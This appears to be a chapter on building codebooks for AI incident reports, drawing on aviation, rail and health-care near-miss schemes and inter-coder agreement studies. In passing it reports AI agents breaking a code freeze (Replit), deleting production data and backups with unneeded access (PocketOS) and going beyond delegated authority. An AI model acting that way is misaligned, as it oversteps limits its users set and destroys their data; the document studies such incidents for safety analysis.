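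Shappell and Wiegmann argue that nobody can compare accidents without fixed categories. They complain that most accident databases were not built around any theory of human error, which left safety programmes to follow researchers' interests and fashions. With stable categories, an organisation can see which errors recur and check whether a remedy reduced them. This is a good argument for using categories to count errors, provided the coders agree, but a weaker one for using them in an investigation, because an investigator doesn't need to compare accidents until the facts are established. It is sensible to investigate first, with Leveson's questions or similar ones, and then code the finished narrative. Coders also need an "other" category that someone reads regularly, because a cause missing from the list will appear there first.

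### What carries over to AI agents

HFACS assumes that the operator is a person. Much of it still applies when the operator is an AI model, mostly at the levels furthest from the accident.

| Part of HFACS | Use for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Skill-based, decision and perceptual errors | Replace with the step that failed: observing, understanding, deciding or executing |
| Violations | Replace with facts about the instruction and its enforcement |
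| Fatigue, illness, fitness for duty | Drop for the agent, keep for the people supervising it |
| Crew coordination | Keep, for exchanges between agent and user or among agents |
| Technological environment | Keep, for tools, permissions and data |
| Supervision | Keep, for whoever deploys and oversees the agent |
| Organisational influences | Keep, for the developer and the deployer |

The HFACS error categories need replacing because they separate a slip from a bad decision by how much conscious thought was involved. Nobody can measure that in a model, and Ergai's coders often confused the two even when coding human errors. The four steps in the table come from Ezell and colleagues, who define each step by the function that failed.

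Violations are harder to adapt because the definition requires wilful disregard of a rule. The Replit agent broke the freeze, but neither press accounts nor the agent's later talk of panic can establish whether it did so wilfully. A codebook can instead ask whether the instruction was among the agent's inputs, whether the action contradicted it, and whether any other safeguard was in place to block the action. For Replit the answers are yes, yes and no. Two coders could reach these answers without agreeing on what, if anything, the agent intended. Because the label "unsafe act" suggests a culpable operator, it could also be replaced with "agent action".

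The scheme's idea of an individual also changes when the operator is an AI model. Fatigue is a condition of one pilot on one day, but a tendency to override instructions, if it comes from training, is present in every copy of the model. A coder who records that tendency as a condition of the operator will make it look like a local problem, when it should be attributed to the developer and may affect every customer who uses that version.

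## Near-miss schemes in aviation, industry and rail

Accident investigators often start work after the people who could explain the event have died, as the captain did when an airliner crashed into the Potomac. Survivors may face severe consequences if they admit a mistake. NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* argues that investigators therefore reason backwards from incomplete facts to a plausible cause. Near misses happen far more often than accidents, and the people involved are usually alive and well enough to describe them. Aviation, industry and the railways have built schemes to collect and code these accounts.

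### A report's path through NASA's system

In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way into Dulles Airport, near Washington, because the crew misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a reporting programme in May 1975. According to General Aviation News (2012), it received no reports, because the FAA could take away a pilot's licence. In April 1976 NASA, which has no such power, opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) with FAA funding.

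The FAA also gave pilots an incentive to report to ASRS, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes. If a pilot reports an inadvertent violation within ten days of committing or discovering it, the FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence. This applies only if the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or incidents that show a pilot to be unqualified.

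The pilot describes the event on a form, online or on paper, with contact details in a strip at the top. Two analysts, each an experienced pilot, controller or mechanic, screen every report within five working days to decide which ones need full analysis. The staff combine reports of the same event into one record. If the narrative is unclear, an analyst can telephone the reporter and add the answers to the record.

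The analyst then codes the report using a taxonomy with fields for what went wrong, who or what detected it, how it ended and what contributed to it. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* publishes the taxonomy alongside the records. The staff return the identification strip to the pilot as proof of filing, remove all identifying details and check the coding. The record then goes into the public database, and NASA destroys the original report.

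Analysts can also send an alert to whoever can fix a hazard. In 2023 they warned the FAA about a holding pattern (the loop that aircraft fly while waiting) at the Gipper navigation beacon. The FAA confirmed that the pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for the pattern, and expected to have the charts corrected by October. NASA cannot order such a correction. By the end of 2023 it had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports.

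The FAA's guide to the database warns that nobody investigates or verifies the reports, except those that lead to alerts. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figure. Some people may report mainly to make themselves look less at fault, and many events go unreported. The guide therefore advises that the data "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends".

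NASA's intake figures show that a change in the number of reports doesn't necessarily reflect a change in danger. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and 8,841 a month in 2023, which doesn't mean flying became 22 times as dangerous. These weaknesses matter much less for finding hazards. For example, one good report was enough to reveal that two charts disagreed.

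### Causal trees and the Eindhoven codes

PRISMA (Prevention and Recovery Information System for Monitoring and Analysis) requires the analyst to draw a tree of causes before coding the narrative, whereas an ASRS analyst can code it directly. According to *Patient safety in the operating room*, PRISMA was developed in and for the steel industry, and hospitals have since adopted it, especially in the Netherlands.

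The analyst builds a tree with the event at the top and its direct causes underneath, then keeps asking why each cause happened. In *The nature and causes of unintended events reported at ten emergency departments*, the analysts stopped when they ran out of objective information, and they left the reporters' presumptions out of the tree. In *Delayed Recognition of Deterioration of Patients in General Wards*, the analysts also stopped at any cause outside the hospital. The causes at the bottom are known in PRISMA as root causes, but some are only the points where the information ran out, and changing those might not prevent a recurrence.

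Each root cause gets a code from the Eindhoven classification model, which has three main groups:

- *Technical* codes cover design, construction and materials.
- *Organisational* codes cover protocols, the transfer of knowledge, management priorities and culture.
- *Human* codes follow a distinction made by the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. Besides the skill-based errors familiar from HFACS, there are rule-based errors, which are failures to apply the right procedure or check, and knowledge-based errors, which are failures of reasoning in an unfamiliar situation.

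The coder has to try the technical codes first, then the organisational ones, and may choose a human code only if none of those fits. This order is meant to counter the habit of blaming whoever was closest to the event. Each group also has a code for external causes, and the medical version adds patient-related factors.

The faulty housing-benefit update described earlier was a near miss in three of the twelve councils, because a clerk stopped the wrong refusals. Suppose one of those councils investigates together with the supplier, and they draw this tree:

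```
Wrong refusals drafted, none sent
|
+-- The update treated blank income fields as high incomes
|   |
|   +-- The program fills a blank with the top income band          [1]
|   |
|   +-- The supplier's tests did not reveal this
|       +-- The test procedure includes no incomplete applications  [2]
|
+-- The council started using the update without a trial run
|   +-- An officer skipped the trial run that council rules require [3]
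|
+-- RECOVERY: a clerk saw the blank fields and stopped the refusals
    +-- Council rules require a clerk to read every refusal         [4]
```

| Item | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technical, design | The software was badly designed. The coder stops here, without asking which programmer made the mistake |
| 2 | Organisational, protocols | No equipment failed, but the test procedure was incomplete |
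| 3 | Human, rule-based, verification | No equipment failed and the rule was clear, but the officer omitted a required check |
| 4 | Recovery, procedure | A planned check worked |

The third code is the least certain. The clerk may suspect that the officer was short of time, but suspicions don't belong in the tree. If an interview with the officer confirmed it, the clerk would add another branch, ending in an organisational code. Missing information therefore tends to leave human codes at the bottom of the tree, despite the prescribed order. This may partly explain why *Delayed Recognition* attributed most of the delays it studied to human failures of monitoring. Its analysts worked from patient records, which are more likely to show that nobody took a measurement than why.

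The codes also depend on who draws the tree. If the council drew it alone, it would probably code the first branch as "technical, external", which *The effect of family-centered care on unplanned emergency room visits* defines as a technical failure beyond the organisation's control. Many organisations buy the AI they use, so many of their analyses would end at this code.

The recovery branch distinguishes this council from the nine where the refusals went out. The supplier's two root causes are the same in all twelve councils, so without a code for recovery the records would not show what prevented the harm. *Crucial factors preceding compulsory psychiatric admission* uses colours to separate acts, circumstances, failed barriers and recovery factors. Under that scheme, the skipped trial run would be coded as a failed barrier. This is useful because it shows that the council already has a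 rule and only needs to make sure people follow it.

### How CIRAS coded drivers' accounts

In 1996 the train company ScotRail began a trial of the Confidential Incident Reporting and Analysis System (CIRAS). A consultant had found that official investigations of trains passing red signals did not identify the causes. The standard form had categories such as "disregard" and "misjudge", and a driver who passed three red signals lost driving duties. In *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (2002), Linda Wright, who helped to build CIRAS, writes that some drivers protected themselves by blaming the brakes or the rails. Others admitted to a momentary lapse of concentration, hoping that the disciplinary process would then not focus on their driving skill.

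Drivers could report in writing or by telephone, but they had to give their names so that the researchers could ask them questions. The researchers interviewed drivers off duty and away from work, recorded and transcribed the conversations with permission, removed identifying details and returned the original forms. Managers never learned who had reported. Every three months, a journal sent to drivers' homes described the reports and the managers' responses.

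Unlike ASRS, CIRAS offered no immunity. If managers learned of an incident by another route, the driver faced the usual discipline. Wright defends this policy, arguing that immunity encourages everyone involved in an event to report it, which inflates the count. ASRS handles these duplicates by merging reports. In June 2000 CIRAS became compulsory for companies across the British rail network, and the number of staff it covered rose from about 5,000 to more than 70,000.

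The original taxonomy had 21 codes for causes:

| Group | Codes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 2 | Equipment failed, equipment worked but was unsuitable |
| Proximal (front-line staff) | 8 | Attention, fatigue, rule violation |
| Intermediate (supervision and support) | 4 | Maintenance, training |
| Distal (the organisation) | 7 | Procedures, rostering, culture |

Four more codes recorded whether a procedure, an individual's action, a technical barrier, or chance had stopped the harm. One driver who had gone from a night shift to early-morning passenger trains fell asleep at 60 miles per hour, and the bell of the cab's warning system woke him. By Wright's definitions, the proximal code would be fatigue, the distal code rostering, and the recovery code "technical".

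The designers kept the list short because they had seen coders disagree at a nuclear plant whose scheme had about 170 codes. Three experienced coders had applied that scheme to 28 incidents and agreed only 42% of the time. To make up for the lost detail, the CIRAS team linked each code to the interview passages that supported it, so an analyst who found many cases coded "procedures" could read what the drivers had said about procedures.

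To test agreement, two coders independently coded the same transcripts. The team divided the number of matching codes by the total number of matching and non-matching codes, ignoring codes that neither coder used. This measure does not subtract chance agreement, but it is much stricter than plain agreement for rare causes. In the earlier rare-cause example, where two coders agreed on 90% of incidents, it would give only 17%. CIRAS coders scored between 84.6% and 86.7% in three trials of about ten transcripts each. In a later trial with 14 incidents from CIRAS and official investigations, the score was 78.4%. On the five CIRAS narratives in that trial, 13 of 18 codes matched.

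### Do near misses have the same causes as accidents?

Collecting near misses to prevent accidents makes sense only if the two share causes. H. W. Heinrich, who had worked mainly in insurance, claimed in 1931 that they did. He is better known for his ratio of 300 accidents without injury and 29 minor injuries for every major injury. *Quality indicators for ICU* points out that people call this ratio a law, although it was only an estimate.

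A more basic objection is that a ratio gives no information about causes. If most of the minor injuries at a chemical plant are cut fingers, better gloves could halve the number of injuries without making an explosion any less likely. *Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (Dekker and Pitzer, 2015) observes that industries whose minor injury figures have levelled off still sometimes have large, unexpected fatal accidents. Heinrich also published some evidence on causes, but he assigned only one cause to each accident, and Wright could not establish who had chosen it or how. The last edition of Heinrich's book, in 1980, rejected the idea that minor and severe accidents share the same causes, on the grounds that it confused what makes accidents frequent with what makes them severe.

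Wright tested the idea by coding 240 incidents from one British train company with the CIRAS taxonomy. She and the psychologist Tjerk van der Schaaf later published the work.

| | Death or injury | Damage only | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal inquiries | 17 | 18 | 11 |
| Red-signal investigations | 0 | 7 | 81 |
| CIRAS reports | 0 | 0 | 106 |
| Codes assigned | 78 | 100 | 572 |
| Codes per incident | 4.6 | 4.0 | 2.9 |

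The more serious incidents had more codes, but this could be because panels of senior managers had investigated them in greater depth. Wright therefore compared the levels of severity by each code's share of the codes at that level. If near misses and accidents have the same causes, these shares should be similar across levels.

None of the four broad groups differed significantly, but three individual codes were significantly more common in the serious incidents. Knowledge-based errors made up 10.2% of the codes for deaths and injuries but 2.3% of those for near misses. The figures were 7.7% and 0.7% for training, and 16.6% and 6.9% for procedures. Wright concludes that the results give the hypothesis qualified support.

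This describes the numbers fairly, but the test could easily have missed real differences. The 78 codes for deaths and injuries came from only 17 incidents. By a rough calculation, if a code made up 5% of the near-miss codes, it would have had to be at least three times as common among deaths and injuries for the test to reliably detect the difference. Two of the 21 codes appeared too rarely to test. The shares of technical and intermediate codes would have differed significantly at the usual 5% threshold, but Wright used a stricter one because she was running several tests.

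The three differences she found may not be real either. Managers look for gaps in training and procedures because they can fix those, and every case of death or injury in the sample came from an inquiry run by managers. Drivers may not realise that they lacked some knowledge. A better test would be to investigate serious and minor incidents in equal depth, but Wright doubts that any company would pay for it.

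Other studies disagree on whether incidents of different severity have the same causes. Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007), in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, found the same patterns of causes in accidents and near misses on the Dutch railways. Salminen and colleagues (1992) found significantly different causes for fatal and non-fatal industrial accidents. Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020), in *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, ask instead whether similar networks of factors lie behind near misses and accidents, since the same few causes could combine differently in an accident. It seems reasonable to use near misses to discover causes, but risky to assume that the most common cause of near misses is also the most common cause of serious harm.

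### The warning from health care

Health care copied aviation's reporting systems on a large scale. In *The problem with incident reporting* (2016), Carl Macrae, who studies safety in both fields, argued that health services concentrated on gathering as many reports as possible and put too little effort into investigating them and acting on the results. In aviation, a report is meant to start an inquiry. A hospital that judges its success by the number of reports can receive thousands and learn very little from them.

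Some researchers think the problem is the data. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) concludes that voluntary reporting in health care led to missing incidents and data that nobody could compare. It recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting of AI incidents, with standard fields and an independent agency to investigate the most significant ones. *A pathway from fragmentation to interoperability through standards-based enterprise architecture* (Wong, Gong and Ushiro, 2025) cites a study of about 2,900 American reports that found major inconsistencies. It calls for a common data structure for patient safety, which language models could help fill in from free text.

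Standard fields would help, and some hazards are so rare that only a very large collection of reports will contain two examples. But if a hospital has no one to investigate the reports a search finds, better data will only make its backlog better organized. Dixon and Frase's proposal for an investigating agency therefore addresses Macrae's concern better than their proposal for standard fields does.

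England has moved in the direction Macrae wanted. In 2022 the National Health Service replaced a framework that required hospitals to investigate every incident above a threshold of seriousness. Hospitals can now concentrate on the incidents they expect to learn most from. In 2023 a national body for investigating health-care safety became legally independent, with powers to protect what witnesses tell it. There is still disagreement about near misses. Woodier set out to study how health care could best learn from them, and during the research also began to ask whether it should try.

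Using counts as targets can also distort them. Wright gives an example from the campaign against smallpox, in which health visitors received a bonus if their area had no cases. They regularly earned it while the disease persisted. When managers rewarded them for finding cases instead, they found many that had gone undiscovered. A company that praises teams for having few AI incidents gives them the same incentive as the original bonus. Wright does not recommend paying for reports either, because people may submit trivial or invented ones.

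### What AI reporting could borrow

AI has no widely adopted near-miss scheme, as Sidhu and colleagues noted. NASA lists health care, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity among the American professions that have followed its example, but not AI. Legally requiring reports of AI near misses, as some have proposed, would bring in more cases but would not by itself produce good narratives.

Follow-up questions would probably help most. Wright discarded 26 of 116 red-signal investigations (22%) because they contained too little information to code the causes. Among 194 incidents reported to CIRAS, where an interviewer could ask drivers what had happened and why, she discarded seven for that reason (4%). The CIRAS drivers had volunteered, so the interviews may not explain the whole difference. An analyst of AI incidents could ask the person who ran the agent what it had permission to do,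 what had changed recently and who or what had stopped it. The analyst would have to ask before the logs are deleted, and ASRS's five working days would be soon enough even under a 30-day retention limit like Anthropic's.

Recovery codes would take very little work to add, and the four from CIRAS already fit several AI cases. In Kastoria, the mother prevented the fraud by noticing inconsistencies in the imitated voice, which would be coded as individual action. If a platform refuses an agent's command to delete a database, the code is "technical". Kumar and colleagues' guardrail field is similar, but it covers controls and not luck. "Chance" may be the most useful of the four, because it identifies near misses in which no safeguard worked and the next event of the same kind could cause harm.

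Protection for reporters is harder to copy. The FAA can promise not to suspend a pilot's licence because it issues the licence. An engineer at an AI company is more likely to fear the employer, and a regulator's promise not to impose fines would not remove that fear. The CIRAS approach suits this case better because an outside body kept the reporter's name from managers. But CIRAS could hide one driver among thousands. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and perhaps a dozen people at one of them might know about a particular test. A description detailed enough to code could identify the reporter even with every name removed, so an AI scheme might have to publish some records late, or only grouped with similar cases.

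## Writing a codebook and coding by hand

A codebook for AI incidents can borrow labels from aviation, rail and health care, such as the recovery codes from CIRAS. But a borrowed label is of little use until someone has written rules for applying it to reports about AI and checked that a second person can follow them.

### From a first sample to a frozen codebook

The work has eight steps.

1. Open-code a random sample. Open coding means writing a sentence on what went wrong in each incident without consulting a list of causes. The sample should include thinly reported incidents, or the codes will fit only the famous ones.
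2. Group the sentences into codes and define each code. Two groups need separate codes if they call for different fixes.
3. Write rules for when each code applies and when it does not, and name the code to use instead.
4. Have two people code a fresh sample without seeing each other's work. The first sample won't do, because its incidents shaped the definitions.
5. Calculate agreement for each code before the coders discuss their differences.
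6. Revise the codes that did badly, then repeat steps 4 and 5 with another fresh sample.
7. Freeze the codebook under a version number and code the rest. Mixing in a few incidents from months earlier will show whether the coders' habits have drifted.
8. After any later change, recode the earlier incidents that it affects.

Some teams start from an existing taxonomy instead. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 incidents involving children this way, adding codes such as over-reliance where the taxonomy did not fit a pilot sample. Using an existing taxonomy saves time and makes results easier to compare. But investigators tend to find the causes they were told to look for, as Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel found in their study of accident manuals. Open-coding a sample first gives some protection against this.

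The AI Incident Database's taxonomy policy calls for definitions clear enough to settle disputes, and it encourages examples. The examples have to match the definitions. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) sorts organisations' responses to incidents and includes both boundary rules and a table of difficult cases. Its rules put a regulator's fine under regulatory actions and not financial remedies, but its table gives a fine from a data protection authority both codes. Two coders will disagree on every such fine if one follows the rule and the other follows the example. A coder could catch this before step 4 by coding the codebook's own examples from the rules alone.

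Step 5 requires a figure for each code because an average doesn't show which codes need work. Jiao and colleagues measured agreement on 150 incidents with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle more than two coders and missing codes. Alpha was 0.73 for categories of harm and 0.67 for failure modes. By Krippendorff's convention, values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions, so the team treats its findings on failure modes as provisional. They also report that coders had trouble telling improper use from malicious use. A better definition may not help much, because the difference depends on the user's intent, which many reports don't establish.

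In step 8, if a code has become narrower, coders need to recheck only the incidents that have it. If it is new or has become broader, they have to recheck all the incidents without it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) expanded the vocabulary for systems such as AI coding assistants in October, but it does not require editors to research the systems in older records. An increase in recorded coding assistants after that date may therefore come partly from the new labels.

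### What to record about each cause

In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues give each incident one primary failure mode, the one closest to the harm, which here was the detector's unreliability. They mention that nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police responded, but they don't count it, even though they call the detector's error ordinary and blame the severity on the procedure around it. A school district that read only their counts would see a reason to buy a better detector but not to change the procedure.

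It seems better to record every contributing factor that has evidence and derive a primary cause afterwards if someone needs one, because other analysts can then apply a different rule to the same data. The advantages of recording only a primary cause are that the shares add up to 100% and coders make only one choice per incident. *The CASE Framework* (2026) has a written rule for that choice, based partly on what would have prevented the failure. One code applies if a correctly designed single agent would have prevented it, and another applies if a human overseer was in place but lacked the capacity or authority to act, so some incidents will meet both conditions.

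For each factor, the codebook needs separate values for "absent", "unknown" and "not applicable". "Absent" means that a source shows the factor was not there, and "unknown" means that the sources don't establish whether it was. "Not applicable" means that the question makes no sense for that system, such as a question about an agent's permissions when the system only writes text. When a source doesn't mention safeguards, Kumar and colleagues code them as "unknown" and never take the omission as evidence that there were none. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to leave out routine "Unknown" tags. This keeps the database tidy, but a blank field can then mean either that the answer is unknown or that nobody looked for it.

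Suppose that in 100 incidents a factor is present in 12, absent in 3, unknown in 65 and not applicable in 20. An analyst who counts everything except "present" as absent will report 12%. Among the 15 incidents where the sources show whether the factor was present, the share is 80%, but that is probably too high, because reporters are more likely to mention a factor's presence than its absence. Among the 80 incidents to which the question applies, the true share could be anywhere from 15% to 96%. Readers can see how uncertain the share is only if the analyst publishes all four counts.

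Each code should also have a word-for-word quotation, so that a second person can check it without rereading every article. A confidence mark records how directly the quotation supports the code. Paeth and colleagues explain that later editors in GMF can upgrade a cause from "potential" to "known" or downgrade it. An analyst can also use such marks to test whether the doubtful cases change the results. Kumar and colleagues flagged 113 records in which it was debatable whether the agent, a person or someone else had acted. Real harm occurred in 33% of the records in which they judged that the agent had acted, and in 32% after they removed the flagged ones. Reassigning all the flagged records to make this share as low or as high as possible gave a range of 27% to 42%.

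Coders should record the facts a report states, such as the task, the tools and the instructions, before they infer any causes. A coder who has already decided that an agent had too much access tends to read a vague sentence about its permissions as confirmation. Measuring agreement separately for facts and causes also shows whether coders read the report differently or only drew different conclusions from it.

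### A codebook entry for excessive access

Excessive access was the reported cause of the PocketOS deletion, but this kind of cause can be missed with existing labels. Kumar and colleagues also label their records with a list of agent risks from OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance. The label "Tool misuse" applies when an agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely but within its granted privileges. An agent that deletes a database using administrator rights it didn't need is still within its privileges, so coders can apply this label without recording that the rights were unnecessary. In the entry below, coders therefore compare the agent's access with what its task required.

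| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Code | Agent had more access than the task needed (version 1.0) |
| Definition | The agent could use a tool, credential or permission that its task did not require, and the harm or near miss occurred through that access |
| Present | The sources describe the task and the access, and the agent could have done the task without that access. Include access that nobody meant to give, such as a password in a readable file |
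| Absent | The sources show that the task required the access through which the harm occurred |
| Unknown | The sources do not describe the task or the access well enough to compare them. Harm alone does not prove excessive access |
| Not applicable | The system could not take actions, only produce content for a person to use |
| Judging need | Consider the type of action and where the agent could take it, such as "delete files in the archive". Do not consider whether the particular action was correct |
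| Use another code | If the agent broke through a working control, use "agent defeated a control". If it made a mistake with access it needed, use "agent's error" |
| Evidence | One quotation for the task and one for the access. An opinion that the agent had too much power is not enough |
| Confidence | "Stated" if someone with knowledge of the system says the task did not need the access. "Inferred" if the coder compared the two |
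| Clear example | PocketOS: during a staging task, the agent used a token with overly broad permissions to delete production data |
| Borderline example | Replit: present, inferred. Development did not require access to live data, but both were in one database. No account lists the agent's permissions |

Here are two short narratives, both invented, to show how a coder would apply it.

> *Invented narrative A.* A hotel chain used an AI agent to draft replies to online reviews. The agent used the manager's login, which could also issue refunds. Over one weekend it refunded 212 guests who had complained. The chain's head of IT said the agent "only ever needed to read reviews and write replies".

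The code is "present", with the confidence mark "stated". The quotation for the task is "draft replies to online reviews", and the quotation for the access is "the manager's login, which could also issue refunds". The harm came through the refunds, which the task did not require. Without the remark from the head of IT, the code would still be "present", but the confidence mark would be "inferred".

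> *Invented narrative B.* A museum told an AI agent to delete duplicate photographs from its digital archive. The agent also deleted 900 originals, and staff recovered all but 40 of them from a backup. "Nobody should give a machine that much power," said the museum's director.

The code is "absent", despite the director's remark. The agent needed permission to delete files in the archive to remove the duplicates, and it used that permission when it caused the harm. Nobody could have limited the permission to duplicates without first identifying them, and if coders counted the lack of such a limit as excessive access, almost every mistake would qualify. The coder should consider "agent's error" instead. If the article had said only that the agent deleted 900 photographs "while working on the archive", the code would be "unknown", because the task might not have involved deleting anything.

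### A study of 695 agent incidents

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, coded incidents by hand to find out how interactions between people and AI agents fail. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who collected 253 agent failures.) They searched all 3,754 records in AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database as of 17 June 2026 for the names of 98 agent products, for the tag "agentic", and for "agent" or "bot" in titles. The search found 979 records, and removing 29 duplicates left 950.

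The researchers then checked every candidate against its linked news reports. They excluded 135 that were not about an agent as they defined it, 52 in which the agent had caused no actual failure or harm, and 68 in which the failure did not arise between the agent and the people around it. That left 695 candidates. Two of the researchers had independently screened 50 candidates, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.85.

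They screened 280 of the 2,775 records that the searches had not returned and found that 23 (8.2%) belonged in the study. All 23 fitted the existing codes, which is some evidence that the list of codes was complete. But at that rate, the 2,775 records include about 230 relevant incidents, so the searches probably found only three-quarters of all the relevant ones.

The study may also count some events twice. Of the 30 incidents with "agent" in the title, six were in both databases. At that rate, the 979 records would have included about 160 duplicates, not 29. The difference could also mean that incidents with "agent" in the title are unusually likely to appear in both databases.

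To write the codebook, two researchers open-coded 200 random incidents and grouped their descriptions by the stage at which the interaction broke down. They revised the codes more than sixteen times and recoded the 200 incidents after each revision. They based each code on observable evidence in the reports rather than guesses about intentions. Both then coded 139 incidents independently before dividing up the other 556. An incident could have several codes and had 1.6 on average.

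| Failure mode | What went wrong | Incidents | With high autonomy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People did not know they were dealing with AI, or in what role it was acting | 88 | 25 | 0.93 |
| Unclear provenance | Users could not tell where information came from or whether a person had checked it | 224 | 40 | 0.92 |
| Limited visibility | Users could not see what the agent was doing, had done or planned to do | 38 | 19 | 0.85 |
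| Insufficient control | Users could not easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 81 | 36 | 0.85 |
| Boundary violation | The agent went beyond what users understood they had delegated | 261 | 91 | 0.89 |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or people | 152 | 38 | 0.80 |
| No timely intervention | The failure was visible, but nobody had time to stop it | 60 | 54 | 0.91 |
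| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person did not work | 42 | 17 | 0.91 |
| No effective repair | Those affected could not undo or correct the result, or get redress | 42 | 20 | 0.79 |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | Over repeated use, the agent moved away from its role or its users' wishes | 56 | 13 | 0.74 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | Permission for one purpose gradually spread to others | 44 | 28 | 0.89 |
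| Unhealthy dependency | Users came to rely on the agent for support, judgement or tasks they used to manage themselves | 54 | 5 | 0.81 |

All 12 modes occurred at both low and high autonomy, where high autonomy means that the agent took the lead between points of human involvement. Kappa for autonomy was 0.95. The researchers warn that their counts show which failures became public, not how common each one is.

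The modes mostly describe what people could know, stop or undo, which helps with designing an interface but less with finding causes. PocketOS is an example of "no timely intervention", because the agent deleted the database and its backups in about nine seconds, and Replit is an example of "insufficient control". Someone looking for agents with excessive access would have to search several modes. The largest mode, "boundary violation", covers both an image tool that lightened an Asian student's skin when she wanted a more professional headshot and an agent that bought eggs for a journalist who had asked it to find cheap ones.

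Wang, Zhu and colleagues coded autonomy only as low or high because reports rarely documented whether an agent needed approval, kept running between tasks, worked in the background or had a wide range of possible actions. An agent whose user approved its plan in advance and one whose user saw only a summary afterwards both count as high, although the first user could have stopped the agent. The researchers add that neither database records how many actions came between the last human input and the harm, whether there was a checkpoint, or whether anyone could reverse the outcome.

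### When high agreement means little

Kappas of 0.74 to 0.93 are high for this kind of work, but some depend on very few incidents. If "limited visibility" was as common among the 139 double-coded incidents as in the whole study, each coder would have assigned it about eight times. Two disagreements would then give a kappa of 0.87 and four would give 0.73, so the reported 0.85 could easily have been much lower.

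The two coders had built the codebook themselves. After sixteen rounds of revision, they shared many understandings that may not be in the written definitions, so their kappa doesn't predict how well a newcomer would do. In aviation, Olsen's self-taught coders agreed far less often than Ergai's trained ones. The coders may also have already known some of the 139 incidents. If the researchers drew them at random from all 695, about 40 would have come from the 200 they had recoded many times.

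In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) avoided this problem by giving an outside engineer only the definitions of six failure classes and descriptions of 20 incidents. The engineer agreed with Bajaj on all 20, for a kappa of 1.00. This tests the written definitions better, but 20 incidents are too few to show that agreement is perfect. The 95% confidence interval for the true agreement rate extends down to 83%, which would mean a kappa of about 0.79. The incidents covered five of the classes, with only about four incidents per class.

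Bajaj discloses that the engineer also wrote a paper that Bajaj cites, so the two may share assumptions about how AI systems fail. They agreed even on four cases that the engineer found ambiguous. Two of these involved false legal advice or citations. Both coders classed them by consequence, as compliance failures, rather than by mechanism, as a model making things up. Another expert could reasonably have done the opposite.

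Agreement between coders is least informative when a reviewer can see the first coder's labels. Suppose a coder gets a yes-or-no code wrong in 20 of 100 incidents, and a reviewer who sees the labels corrects five of those mistakes and accepts the rest. The two will agree on 95 incidents, but 15 of those labels will still be wrong. If the reviewer had coded independently with the same error rate, they would have agreed on only about 68. Kumar and colleagues were therefore right not to publish an agreement figure for their reviewer, although the review may well have improved the data.

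Discussion between coders has a similar effect, so agreement has to be calculated from the labels they chose beforehand. The protocol in *The CASE Framework* calls for calculating kappa before the coders resolve their differences and publishing a reason for each decision. But the first author settles every disagreement, so the disputed codes would reflect one person's judgement even if kappa were high.

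A human baseline for testing a language model, such as the one in MIT's pilot of automated coding, needs the same scrutiny. The most informative check is to give a fresh sample to a coder who knows the codebook only from reading it. For rare codes, the sample should include extra incidents that an earlier coder gave the code, mixed with others so that the new coder cannot guess which are which. Because the code will be more common in such a sample, its kappa is not comparable with one from a random sample.

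## Coding with a language model and measuring its agreement with people

Most teams that collect incident reports don't have time to code them carefully by hand. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics had this problem with workplace injuries long before anyone applied a language model to AI incidents. Its Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses (SOII) collects about 300,000 narratives a year. Alexander Measure's *Automated Coding of Worker Injury Narratives* estimates that the initial coding takes 25,000 hours a year, and that finding and correcting errors takes many more.

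### How the Bureau automated injury coding

The narratives are short. In *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding*, Measure (2017) gives the example of a nurse who was helping a patient into a wheelchair. The patient slipped, and the nurse strained her lower back trying to catch her. The Bureau codes the nurse's occupation and uses OIICS to code the injury as a strain, the body part as the lower back, the event as overexertion in catching, and the source as the patient.

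Hand-written rules work poorly even for job titles. In the 2011 survey, more than 80% of the people coded as janitors and cleaners had job titles containing neither word. Measure therefore trained statistical models on 260,000 narratives that Bureau staff had already coded, to learn which words go with which codes. To test the models, Measure hid the codes of another 1,000 narratives and had three trained coders code each one independently. The table shows how often the coders and the best model matched the original code.

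| Code | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Part of body | 80.0% | 81.4% |
| Nature of injury | 75.4% | 79.5% |
| Occupation | 64.4% | 78.0% |
| Source | 56.5% | 60.0% |
| Event | 47.6% | 49.2% |

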